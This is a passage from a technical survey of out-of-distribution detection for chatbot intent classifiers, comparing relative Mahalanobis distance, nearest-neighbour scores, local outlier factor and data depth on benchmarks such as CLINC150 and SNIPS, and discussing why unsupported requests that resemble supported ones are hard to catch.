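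RMD also does not require the densities to be Gaussian. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with normalising flows, which are neural networks that model more complicated distributions. The flow density alone reached 76.10%. Subtracting a background flow raised this to 78.34%, still below the 81.01% for Gaussian RMD in the same experiments.

### A score that decays during training

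Ren and colleagues also used bacterial DNA sequences, each 250 letters long. The classifier learns ten classes of bacteria, and the OOD sequences come from 60 others. On this task, the quality of the ordinary score depended heavily on when training stopped.

| Convolutional network | After 50,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training data | 88.59% | 99.96% |
| Accuracy on test data | 82.20% | 85.71% |
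| AUROC, Mahalanobis | 66.19% | 53.10% |

The classifier kept improving while the Mahalanobis detector fell almost to chance. RMD rose with accuracy and then levelled off, ending at 68.98%, compared with 66.53% for MSP. A BERT pretrained on DNA behaved the same way. Its Mahalanobis AUROC peaked at 77.49% early in fine-tuning and ended at 55.87%, while RMD finished at 72.04% and MSP at 72.02%.

The ordinary score's peak of 77.49% is higher than RMD's final result, so a developer who stopped training at that point would have had a better detector, though with a classifier about six points less accurate. But finding that point requires OOD examples. RMD is more practical because the developer can train until accuracy stops rising and use the result.

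Ren and colleagues did not test what causes the decay. Overfitting is a plausible cause, since accuracy was 99.96% on training data but 85.71% on test data. An overfitted encoder makes Σ too small for new data, so ID and OOD sequences both receive very large distances. RMD cancels this inflation in every direction that the classes share, which with ten classes is all but nine directions.

Intent classifiers usually train for only a few epochs, and the ordinary score shows no such collapse on CLINC150, where it reaches 97.92%. The DNA results are mainly a warning for developers who train much longer or whose classifier does far better on training utterances than on held-out ones. RMD is easy to compute alongside the ordinary score, so these developers can compare the two at several points in training if they have some unsupported requests to test with.

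### When there are as many classes as features

Linderman and colleagues ran both scores on three image datasets, which differ in how many directions RMD can discard. The figures are again AUROCs.

| ID images | Classes | Features | Near-OOD, MD | Near-OOD, RMD | Far-OOD, MD | Far-OOD, RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 512 | 85.41% | 89.83% | 90.15% | 92.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 512 | 58.86% | 80.17% | 69.29% | 82.97% |
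| ImageNet | 1,000 | 768 | 78.97% | 80.03% | 92.57% | 92.59% |

On ImageNet, the class means can span all 768 dimensions, so RMD discards no direction completely and performs nearly the same as the standard Mahalanobis distance. On the two CIFAR datasets, RMD discards most directions and performs better, even on far-OOD images, because the discarded directions contained more noise than signal for those networks. CLINC150 has a similar ratio of classes to features as CIFAR-100, but RMD doesn't improve results on a fine-tuned BERT, so the number of classes alone does not predict whether RMD will help.

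Janiak and colleagues compared the two scores on twelve ImageNet models. Both accepted an average of 37.2% of OOD images when they accepted 95% of ID images. RMD was better on seven models and the ordinary score on five. In a wider set of models, RMD's largest gains were on those that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, which agrees with the BERT results. With 1,000 classes, RMD can remove few or no directions completely, so these gains likely come from the partial weakening in the formula above, which reduces the influence of directions where the class means differ only a little.

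### RMD as the probability of a new intent

Linderman and colleagues give RMD a second justification. A Dirichlet process mixture is a clustering model with no fixed number of clusters. It always leaves some probability that the next data point comes from a cluster that has not appeared before. Applied to intents with *n* training examples each, the model gives

P(request has a known intent) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − log(α/n)))

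C is the logarithm of a sum over the known intents. Each term is the request's density under one known intent divided by its density under a new intent. The concentration α sets how common new intents are. The probability of a known intent therefore depends on a likelihood ratio much like the one behind RMD.

Their theorem states when C is close to −½ RMD plus a constant. It requires that:

- every intent has the same, sufficiently large number of examples;
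- all intents share one covariance matrix, and the tails of the features are no heavier than a Gaussian's;
- the intent means themselves follow a Gaussian distribution;
- the variance within intents is small compared with the total variance in every direction.

Under these conditions the gap is, with high probability, less than log *K* plus a small error. The log *K* arises because RMD uses only the best intent, while the mixture model adds up the evidence from all of them. For 150 intents it is about 5, or 10 on the RMD scale. Linderman and colleagues consider summing over all intents an advantage of the mixture, since a request that fits several intents equally well is more likely to be supported than its best match alone suggests.

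The last condition fails for intent classifiers. In CLINC150, the two variances are equal in the 619 directions where the intents have the same mean. This changes the ranking of requests. The theorem uses Σ_all as the covariance of the intent means, so a new intent's requests have covariance Σ_all + Σ. In the two-intent example, their vertical variance is then 0.02 instead of 0.01. If the means are treated as known, the mixture model's scores on RMD's scale are 4 for A and 11.8 for B. The mixture model therefore ranks B as more suspicious than A, whereas RMD scores B as perfectly normal.

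The equivalence is much closer if the covariance of the intent means is Σ_b. Requests of a new intent then vary by Σ_b + Σ, which is RMD's background covariance, and the only remaining differences are the log *K* gap and the errors in the estimated means. Linderman and colleagues used Σ_b for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where the mixture's AUROCs matched RMD's to within 0.01 points. On ImageNet they used the covariance of all the data because it worked better, and the AUROCs differed by up to 0.75 points.

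This version turns the score into a probability. Suppose one request in five belongs to a new intent. In the two-intent example, with the means again treated as known, the probability of a new intent is 45% for A, 13% for B and 95% for C. B gets the same 13% as a request at the "transfer" mean. These probabilities are accurate only if the Gaussian model is right, so on a real encoder they would not replace a threshold set on held-out requests.

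The mixture also makes explicit RMD's main assumption that the means of unknown intents come from the same distribution as the means of known ones. Under this assumption, an unsupported request differs from the supported intents only in the ways that the supported intents differ from each other. For a bank's chatbot, this is reasonable when a customer asks about a banking service the chatbot lacks, but much less reasonable when a customer pastes in an error log.

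### Text models without classes

Later tests of RMD on text have mostly used tasks other than classification. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) adapted it to summarisation and translation models, which have no classes. The adapted method fits one Gaussian to the embeddings of the training data and a background Gaussian to those of a large collection of general text, using either the model's input or output embeddings.

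The outside text is necessary because, with a single class, the class mean is the overall mean and Σ_b is zero. An RMD computed from the training data alone would therefore be 0 for every input.

*Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise* (2022) uses the same idea to find stray material inside a document. It fits each Gaussian to 10,000 examples, and the background examples come from C4, a large collection of web pages. It computes the score with and without a given token, and if removing the token lowers the score a lot, the token is probably noise. A variant scores whole sentences.

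*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also applies RMD to large language models, as part of testing whether uncertainty scores track false statements. The method averages the model's internal vectors over the tokens of an answer, measures the distance of that average from the training answers for the task, and subtracts its distance from a broad general corpus. The subtraction keeps an answer from counting as uncertain merely because its wording is rare in general.

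None of these experiments involves intents, but a chatbot could also use general text as its background. The cancellation in 619 directions happens only because RMD fits both Gaussians to the same requests, and general text would vary differently in those directions. If general text had a vertical variance of 0.25 in the two-intent example, with the other background values unchanged, B's marginal distance would fall from 25.8 to 1.8 and its RMD would rise from −0.8 to 23.2. The developer would need a suitable collection of general text but no labelled examples of unsupported requests.

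## Nearest-neighbour scores and other scores without a Gaussian

A detector can also compare a new request directly with stored training requests, without modelling the classes. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score is the distance from the request's feature vector to its k-th closest training example. It uses no class means, covariance matrix or labels, so errors in estimating Σ cannot affect it. However, it uses Euclidean distance, which weights every direction equally.

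### The kNN score

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, developed the score on image classifiers. They had checked the Gaussian assumption with the Henze–Zirkler test, a statistical test for multivariate Gaussian data, and the features of every class failed it at the 5% level. For intents, their method works like this:

1. Run every training utterance through the encoder, divide each feature vector by its length, and store the results.
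2. Normalise the new request's feature vector in the same way.
3. Compute its Euclidean distance to every stored vector.
4. Sort the distances and take the k-th smallest as the score.
5. Reject the request if the score reaches a threshold that 95% of supported requests fall below.

The threshold has to come from held-out requests, because each training utterance is its own nearest neighbour at distance 0.

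After step 1, only the directions of the vectors matter. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine *c* lie √(2 − 2*c*) apart, which is 0 for identical directions and 1.41 for vectors at right angles.

On an ImageNet classifier, normalising the feature vectors lowered the FPR by 61.05 percentage points, to 38.47%, so without it the detector accepted nearly every OOD image. Sun and colleagues explain that ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images, and distances between long vectors are large. Suppose an ID vector and its nearest neighbour both have length 30 and their cosine is 0.8. The distance between them is 19.0. An OOD vector of length 10 whose nearest neighbour has length 20 and cosine 0.5 is only 17.3 away from it. Normalisation changes these distances to 0.63 and 1.0, so the OOD vector is now farther from its neighbour than the ID vector is. Normalisation probably matters less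 for intents, since RoBERTa's intent means on CLINC150 are almost equally long.

### The link to density

The k-th distance is equivalent to an estimate of how densely supported requests occupy the area around the new one. Draw a ball around the new vector that just reaches its k-th neighbour. The ball contains *k* of the *n* stored vectors. Normalised vectors with *d* features lie on the surface of a sphere, which has *d* − 1 dimensions, so the part of the surface inside a small ball of radius *r* is proportional to r^(d−1). Dividing the share of vectors by this area gives

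estimated density = k / (c × n × r^(d−1))

where *c* is a constant. A larger distance always means a lower density, so both rank requests the same way. With 768 features, a distance that is 1% larger makes the estimated density about 2,000 times lower. The estimate is therefore of little use as a number, but a threshold only needs the ranking.

Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on this distance gives the same decisions as a threshold on the estimated probability that an input is ID. The proof replaces the Gaussian assumption with the assumption that OOD inputs are spread evenly across the region where ID inputs are rare. Unsupported requests that cluster close to supported intents violate this assumption.

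The density estimate approaches the true density as the training set grows, but very slowly in high dimensions. One term in the bound on its error is (k/n)^(1/(d−1)). For CLINC150's 15,000 training utterances, with k = 10 and d = 768, this term is 0.99, so the bound is almost uninformative unless the features vary in far fewer than 767 directions.

### Choosing k

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of *k* from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they stored only 1% of the ImageNet features, the best value fell to 10. Averaging the distances to the *k* nearest neighbours worked about as well as using the k-th distance alone.

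An intent classifier needs a much smaller *k*, because CLINC150 has only 100 training utterances per intent. Suppose each intent forms a tight cluster and the clusters lie at right angles to each other, as they roughly do in RoBERTa's features. A supported request then has 100 neighbours at a distance of almost 0, and all the others are at 1.41. An unsupported request halfway between two intents has 200 neighbours at 0.77. With k = 50, the supported request scores about 0 and the unsupported one 0.77, so the detector correctly ranks the unsupported request as more unusual. With k = 150, the scores are 1.41 and 0.77, and the ranking is reversed.

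### How the geometry differs from Mahalanobis

The two-intent example from earlier shows the effect of comparing requests with individual utterances instead of means. The "transfer" utterances lie at (±1, ±0.1), in two groups with nothing between them. The table gives the distance from each request to the nearest training utterance, without normalisation.

| Request | Mahalanobis score | Nearest-neighbour distance |
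|---|---|---|
| At (1, 0), among "transfer" utterances | 1 | 0.1 |
| At the "transfer" mean, (0, 0) | 0 | 1.0 |
| A, at (2, 0) | 4 | 1.0 |
| B, at (0, 0.5) | 25 | 1.1 |
| C, at (8, 0) | 16 | 3.0 |

The "transfer" mean is the most normal point by the Mahalanobis score, although no request lands near it. It is correctly scored as unusual by the nearest-neighbour distance. A real intent could split into groups like this if customers phrase it in two very different ways. The same problem can occur when a class's features form a curve, because the mean may lie off the curve.

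The nearest-neighbour distance does worse on B, barely separating it from A or from the "transfer" mean. B is unusual only in the vertical direction, where supported requests hardly vary, and the plain distance gives no extra weight to that direction.

Normalisation would make C undetectable. C points in the same direction as the "balance" utterances, so after division by length it would lie only 0.02 from the nearest one. B would become easier to detect, since no training utterance points in its direction.

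The kNN score gives little weight to small-variance directions, and this could matter a lot in a fine-tuned encoder. RoBERTa's features on CLINC150 have an average cosine of 0.96 with their intent mean, so two normalised features from the same intent are typically separated by a squared distance of about 0.16. Suppose that an unsupported request lies 0.1 away from supported ones in a direction where their standard deviation is 0.01. This adds 100 to its Mahalanobis score, which is about 2.6 standard deviations of that score under the Gaussian model, but only 0.01 to its squared Euclidean distances. Podolskiy and colleagues found that Euclidean distance to the intent means, which also gives these directions little weight, performed far worse than Mahalanobis distance on such features.

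### Memory and speed

In 32-bit numbers, the 15,000 vectors that kNN stores for CLINC150 take 15,000 × 768 × 4 bytes, or about 46 MB. Mahalanobis distance needs about 2.8 MB, with 0.5 MB for the 150 means and 2.4 MB for the shared covariance matrix. Both are small compared with an encoder of several hundred megabytes. The kNN store grows with the training set, to about 94 MB for ROSTD, while the covariance matrix stays the same size. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, add that a developer usually has to maintain a search index over the stored features when the reference data change.

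The kNN score can be faster or slower than the Mahalanobis score, depending on how the Mahalanobis score is computed. Comparing a request with all 15,000 vectors takes about 11.5 million multiplications. For 150 intents, the Mahalanobis score takes about 88 million if it uses one matrix-vector multiplication per class, as Talur and colleagues count it. It takes about 0.7 million if the developer rescales the means with Σ once, stores them, and rescales each request in the same way.

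Sun and colleagues measured 35.83 milliseconds per ImageNet image with the Mahalanobis score, 10.31 with kNN and 7.04 with MSP. Storing 1% of the features cut kNN's time to 7.04 milliseconds and barely changed the FPR, from 54.68% to 54.32%. Sampling 1% wouldn't suit CLINC150, where it would leave one utterance per intent.

### Comparisons on images

kNN beat the Mahalanobis score on average on a CIFAR-10 network trained with cross-entropy, but the individual results were mixed. The table gives the share of OOD images each score accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

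| OOD images | kNN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 28.0% | 9.2% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 18.5% | 67.7% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Textures | 26.7% | 23.2% |
| Places | 47.8% | 83.5% |
| Average | 29.2% | 37.9% |

The Mahalanobis score was better on three of the five sets but failed badly on the other two, while the kNN score was more consistent. The gap was much larger on an ImageNet classifier, where the average FPR was 54.7% for kNN and 87.4% for Mahalanobis. On a vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, kNN was better on all four OOD sets. On one set of scenes, its FPR was 48.4%, compared with 80.5% for Mahalanobis.

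In these comparisons, Sun and colleagues' kNN score uses normalised features, while the Mahalanobis score they took from Lee and colleagues does not. Müller and Hein found that normalisation also improves the Mahalanobis score on most image models, so part of kNN's advantage probably comes from normalisation rather than from dropping the Gaussian.

### Comparisons on text

On text, Uppaal and colleagues computed both scores from the same RoBERTa features and mostly found the opposite ranking. FPR in the table is the share of OOD texts accepted as in-distribution.

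| ID data | OOD data | Encoder | AUROC, kNN | AUROC, Mahalanobis | FPR, kNN | FPR, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | seven other collections (average) | fine-tuned | 94.9% | 96.3% | 28.1% | 19.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups | OOD queries of CLINC150 | fine-tuned | 95.3% | 96.4% | 24.7% | 18.9% |
| IMDB reviews | SST-2 review sentences | fine-tuned | 86.5% | 89.3% | 74.1% | 61.8% |
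| Some news topics | other news topics | fine-tuned | 91.8% | 87.6% | 51.3% | 50.2% |
| Some news topics | other news topics | unmodified | 81.6% | 55.0% | 84.5% | 93.9% |

The fine-tuned news row uses an encoder with extra pretraining on the news texts to avoid the duplicated cross-entropy figures. The other fine-tuned rows use cross-entropy.

The Mahalanobis score had the higher AUROC in all 24 comparisons between different collections. These comparisons cover eight pairs of datasets and three training objectives, but 21 of them use 20 Newsgroups as ID data.

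On the news topics, the test that most resembles a chatbot's problem, kNN's AUROC was 4.2 points higher. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts, both scores accepted about half of the OOD texts, so switching would not help a developer who uses that threshold.

The two patterns may arise because text from another collection differs from the training data in low-variance directions, where the Mahalanobis score magnifies differences, while a news item on an unseen topic differs mainly in the directions that separate the known topics. This explanation agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that the leading directions matter most for near-OOD images, but Uppaal and colleagues did not test it.

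The largest gap in the table, 81.6% against 55.0%, is for the unmodified encoder. The kNN score is clearly better for a developer who has to use its features, though fine-tuning the encoder helps more than changing the score.

### The local outlier factor

A single kNN threshold for all intents is too strict for intents whose requests spread widely and too loose for compact ones, just as with the shared covariance. The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects this by comparing a request's surroundings with those of its neighbours. Lin and Xu used it to detect unknown intents. For a request A:

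1. Find the *k* nearest training utterances of A.
2. For each neighbour B, take the larger of two distances: from A to B, and from B to its own k-th neighbour. This is the reachability distance.
3. Average the reachability distances and invert the result to get the local density of A.
4. Compute the local densities of the neighbours in the same way, and divide their average by the density of A.

A local outlier factor (LOF) score near 1 means that a point lies in an area about as dense as its neighbours' areas, and a score well above 1 marks an outlier. Suppose that utterances of a compact intent lie 0.1 apart and those of a spread-out intent lie 0.4 apart. An unsupported request 0.3 from the compact intent has a smaller kNN distance than an ordinary request for the spread-out intent, which is 0.4 from its neighbours. LOF ranks the two correctly, with a score of 3 for the unsupported request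 and 1 for the ordinary one.

Lin and Xu computed LOF on features from a bidirectional LSTM and compared it with DOC, which sets a separate confidence threshold for each intent. The table gives the macro F1 on unknown intents, averaged over ten runs, with 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents known.

| Dataset and share of intents known | DOC, softmax loss | LOF, softmax loss | LOF, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
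| SNIPS, 25% | 72.8 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| SNIPS, 50% | 65.7 | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| SNIPS, 75% | 61.8 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| ATIS, 25% | 63.6 | 67.3 | 69.6 |
| ATIS, 50% | 63.3 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| ATIS, 75% | 38.7 | 38.9 | 39.6 |

With the same softmax loss, LOF scores 3 to 4 points higher than DOC on SNIPS. Replacing that loss with one that makes intents more compact adds as much as 14.7 points. On ATIS, where all intents concern flights, neither change helps much once half the intents are known. As in Podolskiy and colleagues' experiments on CLINC150, the choice of features affects the results more than the choice of score.

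On the 150 intents of CLINC150, Xu and colleagues found that LOF scored 0.1 to 1.6 F1 points lower than the Mahalanobis distance, which Lin and Xu did not test. *A Post-processing Method for Detecting Unknown Intent of Dialogue System* (2020) applies LOF to the hidden layer before the logits, on the grounds that this layer holds more high-level meaning than the logits.

Results on images conflict. *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (2021) reports that LOF beats the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues on difficult pairs such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. But Sun and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, and on that network LOF accepted 40.1% of OOD images while kNN accepted 11.1%.

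### Data depth

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, replace the distance to a mean with data depth, a measure of how central a point is within a group. Their detector, TRUSTED, first averages a text's vectors over all layers of the encoder. It then takes the training examples of the class that the classifier predicted and computes the depth in three steps:

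1. Draw many random directions, and project the new vector and the training vectors onto each.
2. For each direction, compute the share of training vectors on either side of the new one, and keep the smaller share.
3. Average these shares over all directions.

The depth is close to 0.5 for a point in the middle of the class and 0 for a point beyond all the training vectors in every direction. A point with a low depth is treated as OOD. The method doesn't require inverting a matrix, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of directions, examples and features.

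Depth depends on ranks, not distances, so a few extreme training vectors cannot distort it much. But it handles classes made up of several groups badly. For the four "transfer" utterances, the average depth over all directions in the plane is 0.5 at the empty centre, 0.35 for B and 0.26 for an ordinary request at (1, 0), so the ordinary request looks the least normal of the three. Four points in two groups are an extreme case, but the Mahalanobis score has the same weakness. Like kNN, depth doesn't magnify small-variance directions, because a random direction in 768 dimensions has only a small component along any one of them.

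Colombo and colleagues tested classifiers of newsgroup topics, film reviews and question types, using other datasets as OOD data. They covered 1,440 combinations of datasets, encoders, random seeds and training lengths.

| Score | Vector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | last layer | 93.8 ± 9.8 |
| Mahalanobis | average of all layers | 81.2 ± 15.3 |
| Depth | last layer | 92.6 ± 8.0 |
| Depth (TRUSTED) | average of all layers | 97.0 ± 4.0 |

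The Mahalanobis score is slightly ahead on the last layer alone, so TRUSTED's 3.2-point gain comes from combining its depth score with averaged layers. The Mahalanobis score falls with averaged layers. This contradicts Chen, Bi and colleagues, who found that averaging helped a lot. One possible reason is that Colombo and colleagues' formula fits the distance to the predicted class alone, which implies a separate covariance matrix for each class, estimated from far fewer examples.

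TRUSTED's advantage over the Mahalanobis score also depends on the dataset. On IMDB film reviews, TRUSTED reached 98.6% and the Mahalanobis score 93.3%. On question types, the task most similar to intent classification, the Mahalanobis score was ahead, 99.0% to 97.6%. With RoBERTa, the Mahalanobis score also overtook TRUSTED after 10,000 training steps. None of the datasets contains intents, so there is little reason to prefer depth for a chatbot.

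### Boxes and balls

Yahiaoui and colleagues look for a compromise between fitting one ellipsoid per class and storing every example. They divide each class into clusters and record the minimum and maximum of every feature in each cluster, which defines a box. For each input, they count the features that fall outside each box and use the smallest count as the score. They tested the method on image classifiers.

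One box per intent would take only about 0.9 MB for CLINC150, but a new supported request would often fall outside its intent's box. If an intent has 100 training utterances, the chance that a new request falls outside their range on any given feature is 2/101, whatever the distribution, so it would do so on about 15 of the 768 features on average. With five utterances per intent, the average would be 256 features. The threshold therefore has to be set on held-out requests here too.

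*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tests a relative of kNN on assistants that answer questions from a fixed collection of documents. It uses embeddings from an unmodified sentence encoder, reduced to a few principal components of the document collection. Whereas kNN fixes the number of neighbours and measures their distance, this method fixes the radius of a ball around the query and takes a majority vote among the training queries inside it. If the ball is empty, the query counts as OOD. The training data contain as many OOD queries, mostly from other domains, as ID ones. Developers of a new chatbot rarely have such data.

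They chose the components either by variance or by how well they separated ID from OOD queries, and the two methods worked about equally well. The high-variance directions of an unmodified encoder seem to be enough to detect queries from clearly different domains. Their baselines include kNN with k = 3 and Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian, but they mainly conclude that low-dimensional detectors are competitive with asking a large language model to judge each query, and cheaper.

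### Differences between methods and between runs

Most of these comparisons don't show whether the gap between two scores is larger than the variation between runs. Lin and Xu give averages without spreads, as do Uppaal and colleagues in their main comparison. Colombo and colleagues' spreads of ±4.0 and ±9.8 combine easy and hard datasets, so they are a poor measure of how much a score changes when a developer retrains the same model.

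Talur and colleagues' 20 repeated runs with five examples per intent give a rough estimate of the variation between runs, although they did not test kNN. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score with shrinkage varied by ±0.4 points on CLINC150 and by ±3.3 on SNIPS, where the held-out intents also changed. In Uppaal and colleagues' eight comparisons across collections, the average gap between kNN and Mahalanobis was 1.6 points. A gap of that size would usually show in a single run of each method on CLINC150, but on SNIPS it would take nearly 40 independent runs of each for the gap to reach two standard errors. Computing both scores on the same trained encoder and split reduces the number of runs needed, because much of the variation then affects both equally.

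*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* handles the problem by ranking detectors within each experiment and treating them as tied unless a statistical test finds a difference between them. It covers only image classifiers. For convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes performed best on near-OOD images, but geometry-based scores, including one that uses nearest neighbours, caught up as the OOD images became more distant. For fine-tuned vision transformers, most scores in the top group measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main subspace of the training data.

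That last result fits the text experiments, in which the Mahalanobis score beat kNN on a fine-tuned transformer whenever the OOD text came from another collection. The Mahalanobis score is therefore the better default for intents with enough training data. The kNN score is worth testing when the encoder is unmodified, when the unsupported requests closely resemble the supported ones, or when there are too few examples to estimate Σ. In the last case, shrinkage is an alternative that takes less computation, and Talur and colleagues' experiments directly support it on intents.

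## Unsupported requests that resemble supported ones

CLINC150 has an intent called "text", which covers only sending a text message. Podolskiy and colleagues found that their best detector, a fine-tuned RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score, accepted "read my friend's text message" as an example of this intent. An assistant that makes this mistake starts writing a message when the user wanted to hear one. Podolskiy and colleagues consider such cases, where an assistant supports only one of two related actions, the greatest challenge for the score.

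### Real errors and mislabelled queries

Some of the apparent errors on CLINC150 are correct decisions. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the worst ones to mislabelled test queries, such as a request for today's weather forecast that is labelled OOD. A detector that accepts this request is right but is scored as wrong. They give a second example, a question about Jennifer Aniston's age that the detector assigned to the intent for asking the assistant's age. This one looks like a detector error. The OOD label is correct, because the assistant would reply with its own age.

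Mislabelled queries matter more as detectors get better. Suppose a share *f* of the OOD test queries are really supported requests. A perfect detector scores them like any other supported request, so each of them outranks a supported query only half the time, and the highest AUROC it can reach is

1 − f/2

RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score reached 98.4% on CLINC150. If 32 of the 1,000 OOD test queries were mislabelled, that alone would explain the missing 1.6 points. Podolskiy and colleagues give examples of mislabelled queries but don't count them, so the share of genuine failures is unclear. A developer can estimate it by sorting the OOD test queries by score, reading those the detector ranked as most normal, and checking whether any supported intent would have given the right response.

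The problem is clearer in SNIPS, where one of the seven intents finds creative works such as films or books and another finds film screenings. The test is much harder when only one of these two similar intents is supported. Podolskiy and colleagues explain that when the supported one is the screenings intent, the encoder learns too little from the other supported intents about what exactly makes a request about a screening.

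There are 21 ways to choose five of the seven intents as supported, and 10 of them separate this pair. The average results on SNIPS therefore mix an easy test with a hard one in about equal parts. An average for each would be more useful to a developer, who has one list of intents and wants to know which test it resembles.

### Held-out intents from the same domain

Zhang and colleagues built three benchmarks whose held-out intents all resemble supported ones. For two of them, they used the banking and credit card domains of CLINC150, which have 15 intents each. In each domain they kept ten intents as supported and held out five, chosen by hand because they resembled some of the ten. In the banking domain, for example, "bill balance" is supported and "bill due" is not. The third benchmark is the BANKING77 split described earlier. All three use CLINC150's OOD queries as far-OOD requests.

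They fine-tuned five encoders on five or ten examples per supported intent and no unsupported examples, and used MSP as the detector. The next table gives RoBERTa's results with ten examples per intent; it was generally the best of the five. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall and the test set sizes.

| Supported intents | Unsupported requests | Unsupported requests caught | Supported requests wrongly rejected |
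|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on banking | far-OOD | 95.6% | about 9% |
| 10 on banking | near-OOD | 86.4% | about 23% |
| 10 on credit cards | far-OOD | 94.6% | about 12% |
| 10 on credit cards | near-OOD | 83.9% | about 19% |
| 50 from BANKING77 | far-OOD | 94.0% | about 17% |
| 50 from BANKING77 | near-OOD | 79.1% | about 34% |

On BANKING77, the detector rejects a third of the supported requests and still misses a fifth of the near-OOD ones. On the two smaller domains, the classifier almost never mistakes one supported intent for another. In the near-OOD banking test, it labelled 76.6% of supported requests correctly, and nearly all the rest were wrongly rejected.

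These figures somewhat overstate how well detection would work in practice. Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold on development queries that included unsupported ones, and they tuned it separately for near-OOD and far-OOD requests. A working chatbot has one threshold for both and usually has no unsupported examples to tune it on.

More training data did not remove the problem. Training RoBERTa on all the banking examples instead of five per intent raised its confidence on near-OOD requests. ToD-BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on conversations between users and task-oriented assistants, had no advantage either.

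They also tested whether shared words cause the mistakes. For three pairs of intents that RoBERTa often confused, they hid the five words that the two intents most often shared. Most of the errors remained, so shared keywords are not the whole cause. Hiding the words left little of one question about a bill's due date except "what day" and "my water", but the classifier still assigned it to "bill balance" with a probability of 0.84. A sentence with half its words hidden is an odd input, though, so the high confidence may partly reflect how softmax classifiers treat odd inputs in general.

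Zhang and colleagues did not test the Mahalanobis score, and existing results for it come from milder or different tests. Xu and colleagues held out intents from all ten domains of CLINC150 and used a recurrent encoder. Ren and colleagues designed relative Mahalanobis distance for near-OOD inputs, but their intent experiment used CLINC150's own OOD queries. Uppaal and colleagues ran the closest test on a fine-tuned transformer, using held-out news topics, and the Mahalanobis score accepted about half of the OOD items. The score would probably beat MSP on the banking intents too, but these experiments give no reason to expect it to detect near-OOD requests as well as far-OOD ones.

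### What fine-tuning keeps

The cross-entropy loss rewards the encoder only for separating the supported intents from one another. If "text" is the only supported intent about messages, the topic is enough to identify it, and the difference between sending and reading a message never affects the loss. Fine-tuning may even reduce that difference in the features, because the encoder has to become less sensitive to the verb to bring "send", "write" and "shoot him a text" into one cluster.

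In the extreme case, an unsupported request and a supported one get the same feature vector *h*. The Mahalanobis score, RMD, the kNN distance and the softmax probabilities are all functions of *h*, so they are the same for both requests, and no threshold can accept one and reject the other. Partial overlap also limits the scores, as mislabelled queries do. If a fifth of the unsupported requests have feature vectors distributed exactly like those of supported ones, no score computed from those vectors can have an AUROC above 90%.

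Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on only airplanes, cats and trucks, then used photographs of dogs as OOD inputs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Among those three classes, any feature that marks an animal identifies a cat, so the network could learn the task without features that distinguish cats from dogs.

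Fine-tuning can also shrink a distinction without erasing it, in which case the Mahalanobis score may still reflect the distinction when Euclidean distance barely does. Suppose that before fine-tuning, "read" and "send" requests lie 1 apart along some direction in which supported requests have a standard deviation of 0.1. The gap is ten standard deviations, so it adds 100 to the Mahalanobis score. If fine-tuning compresses everything along that direction by a factor of 100, the gap becomes 0.01 and the standard deviation 0.001. The gap still adds 100 to the Mahalanobis score, but it now has little effect on Euclidean distances. The distinction is lost only if the gap shrinks relative to the variation of supported requests. If the gap falls to 0.01 while the standard deviation stays at 0.1, it adds only 0.01 to the Mahalanobis score, and rescaling that direction cannot recover the distinction.

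Experiments by Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, suggest that distinctions often survive in this compressed form. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as cats with ships, and trained a network on only the five merged labels. The features collapsed into five clusters, as neural collapse predicts, but each cluster still contained two smaller ones, even after 1,000 epochs of training. An unsupervised clustering method recovered the original classes from the features, and a linear classifier trained on the recovered labels reached over 93% accuracy on all ten classes, about what the same network achieves with the true labels.

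This is only partly encouraging for an intent detector. The network was trained on thousands of cats and ships, whereas an encoder is fine-tuned without any examples of an unsupported intent. The merged classes also have little in common. Cats and dogs are closer to the chatbot's problem, and they overlapped in Li and colleagues' experiment. On text, Chen, Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning made some information, including sentence length and word order, harder to recover from the features.

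### Testing whether the information is still there

A near-OOD failure can thus have two causes, which need different fixes. Either the features no longer separate the two kinds of request, or they do but the score gives too little weight to the directions that separate them. Li and colleagues distinguish these causes by training a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images and measuring its AUROC on held-out images. This "oracle" uses OOD examples that a real detector lacks, so its AUROC serves as an estimate of the best result that any score on those features could reach.

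A developer can run a version of this test on intents:

1. Hold out a few supported intents that have close neighbours among the others, and fine-tune the encoder on the rest.
2. Compute feature vectors for the held-out intents and for new utterances of the intents that remain.
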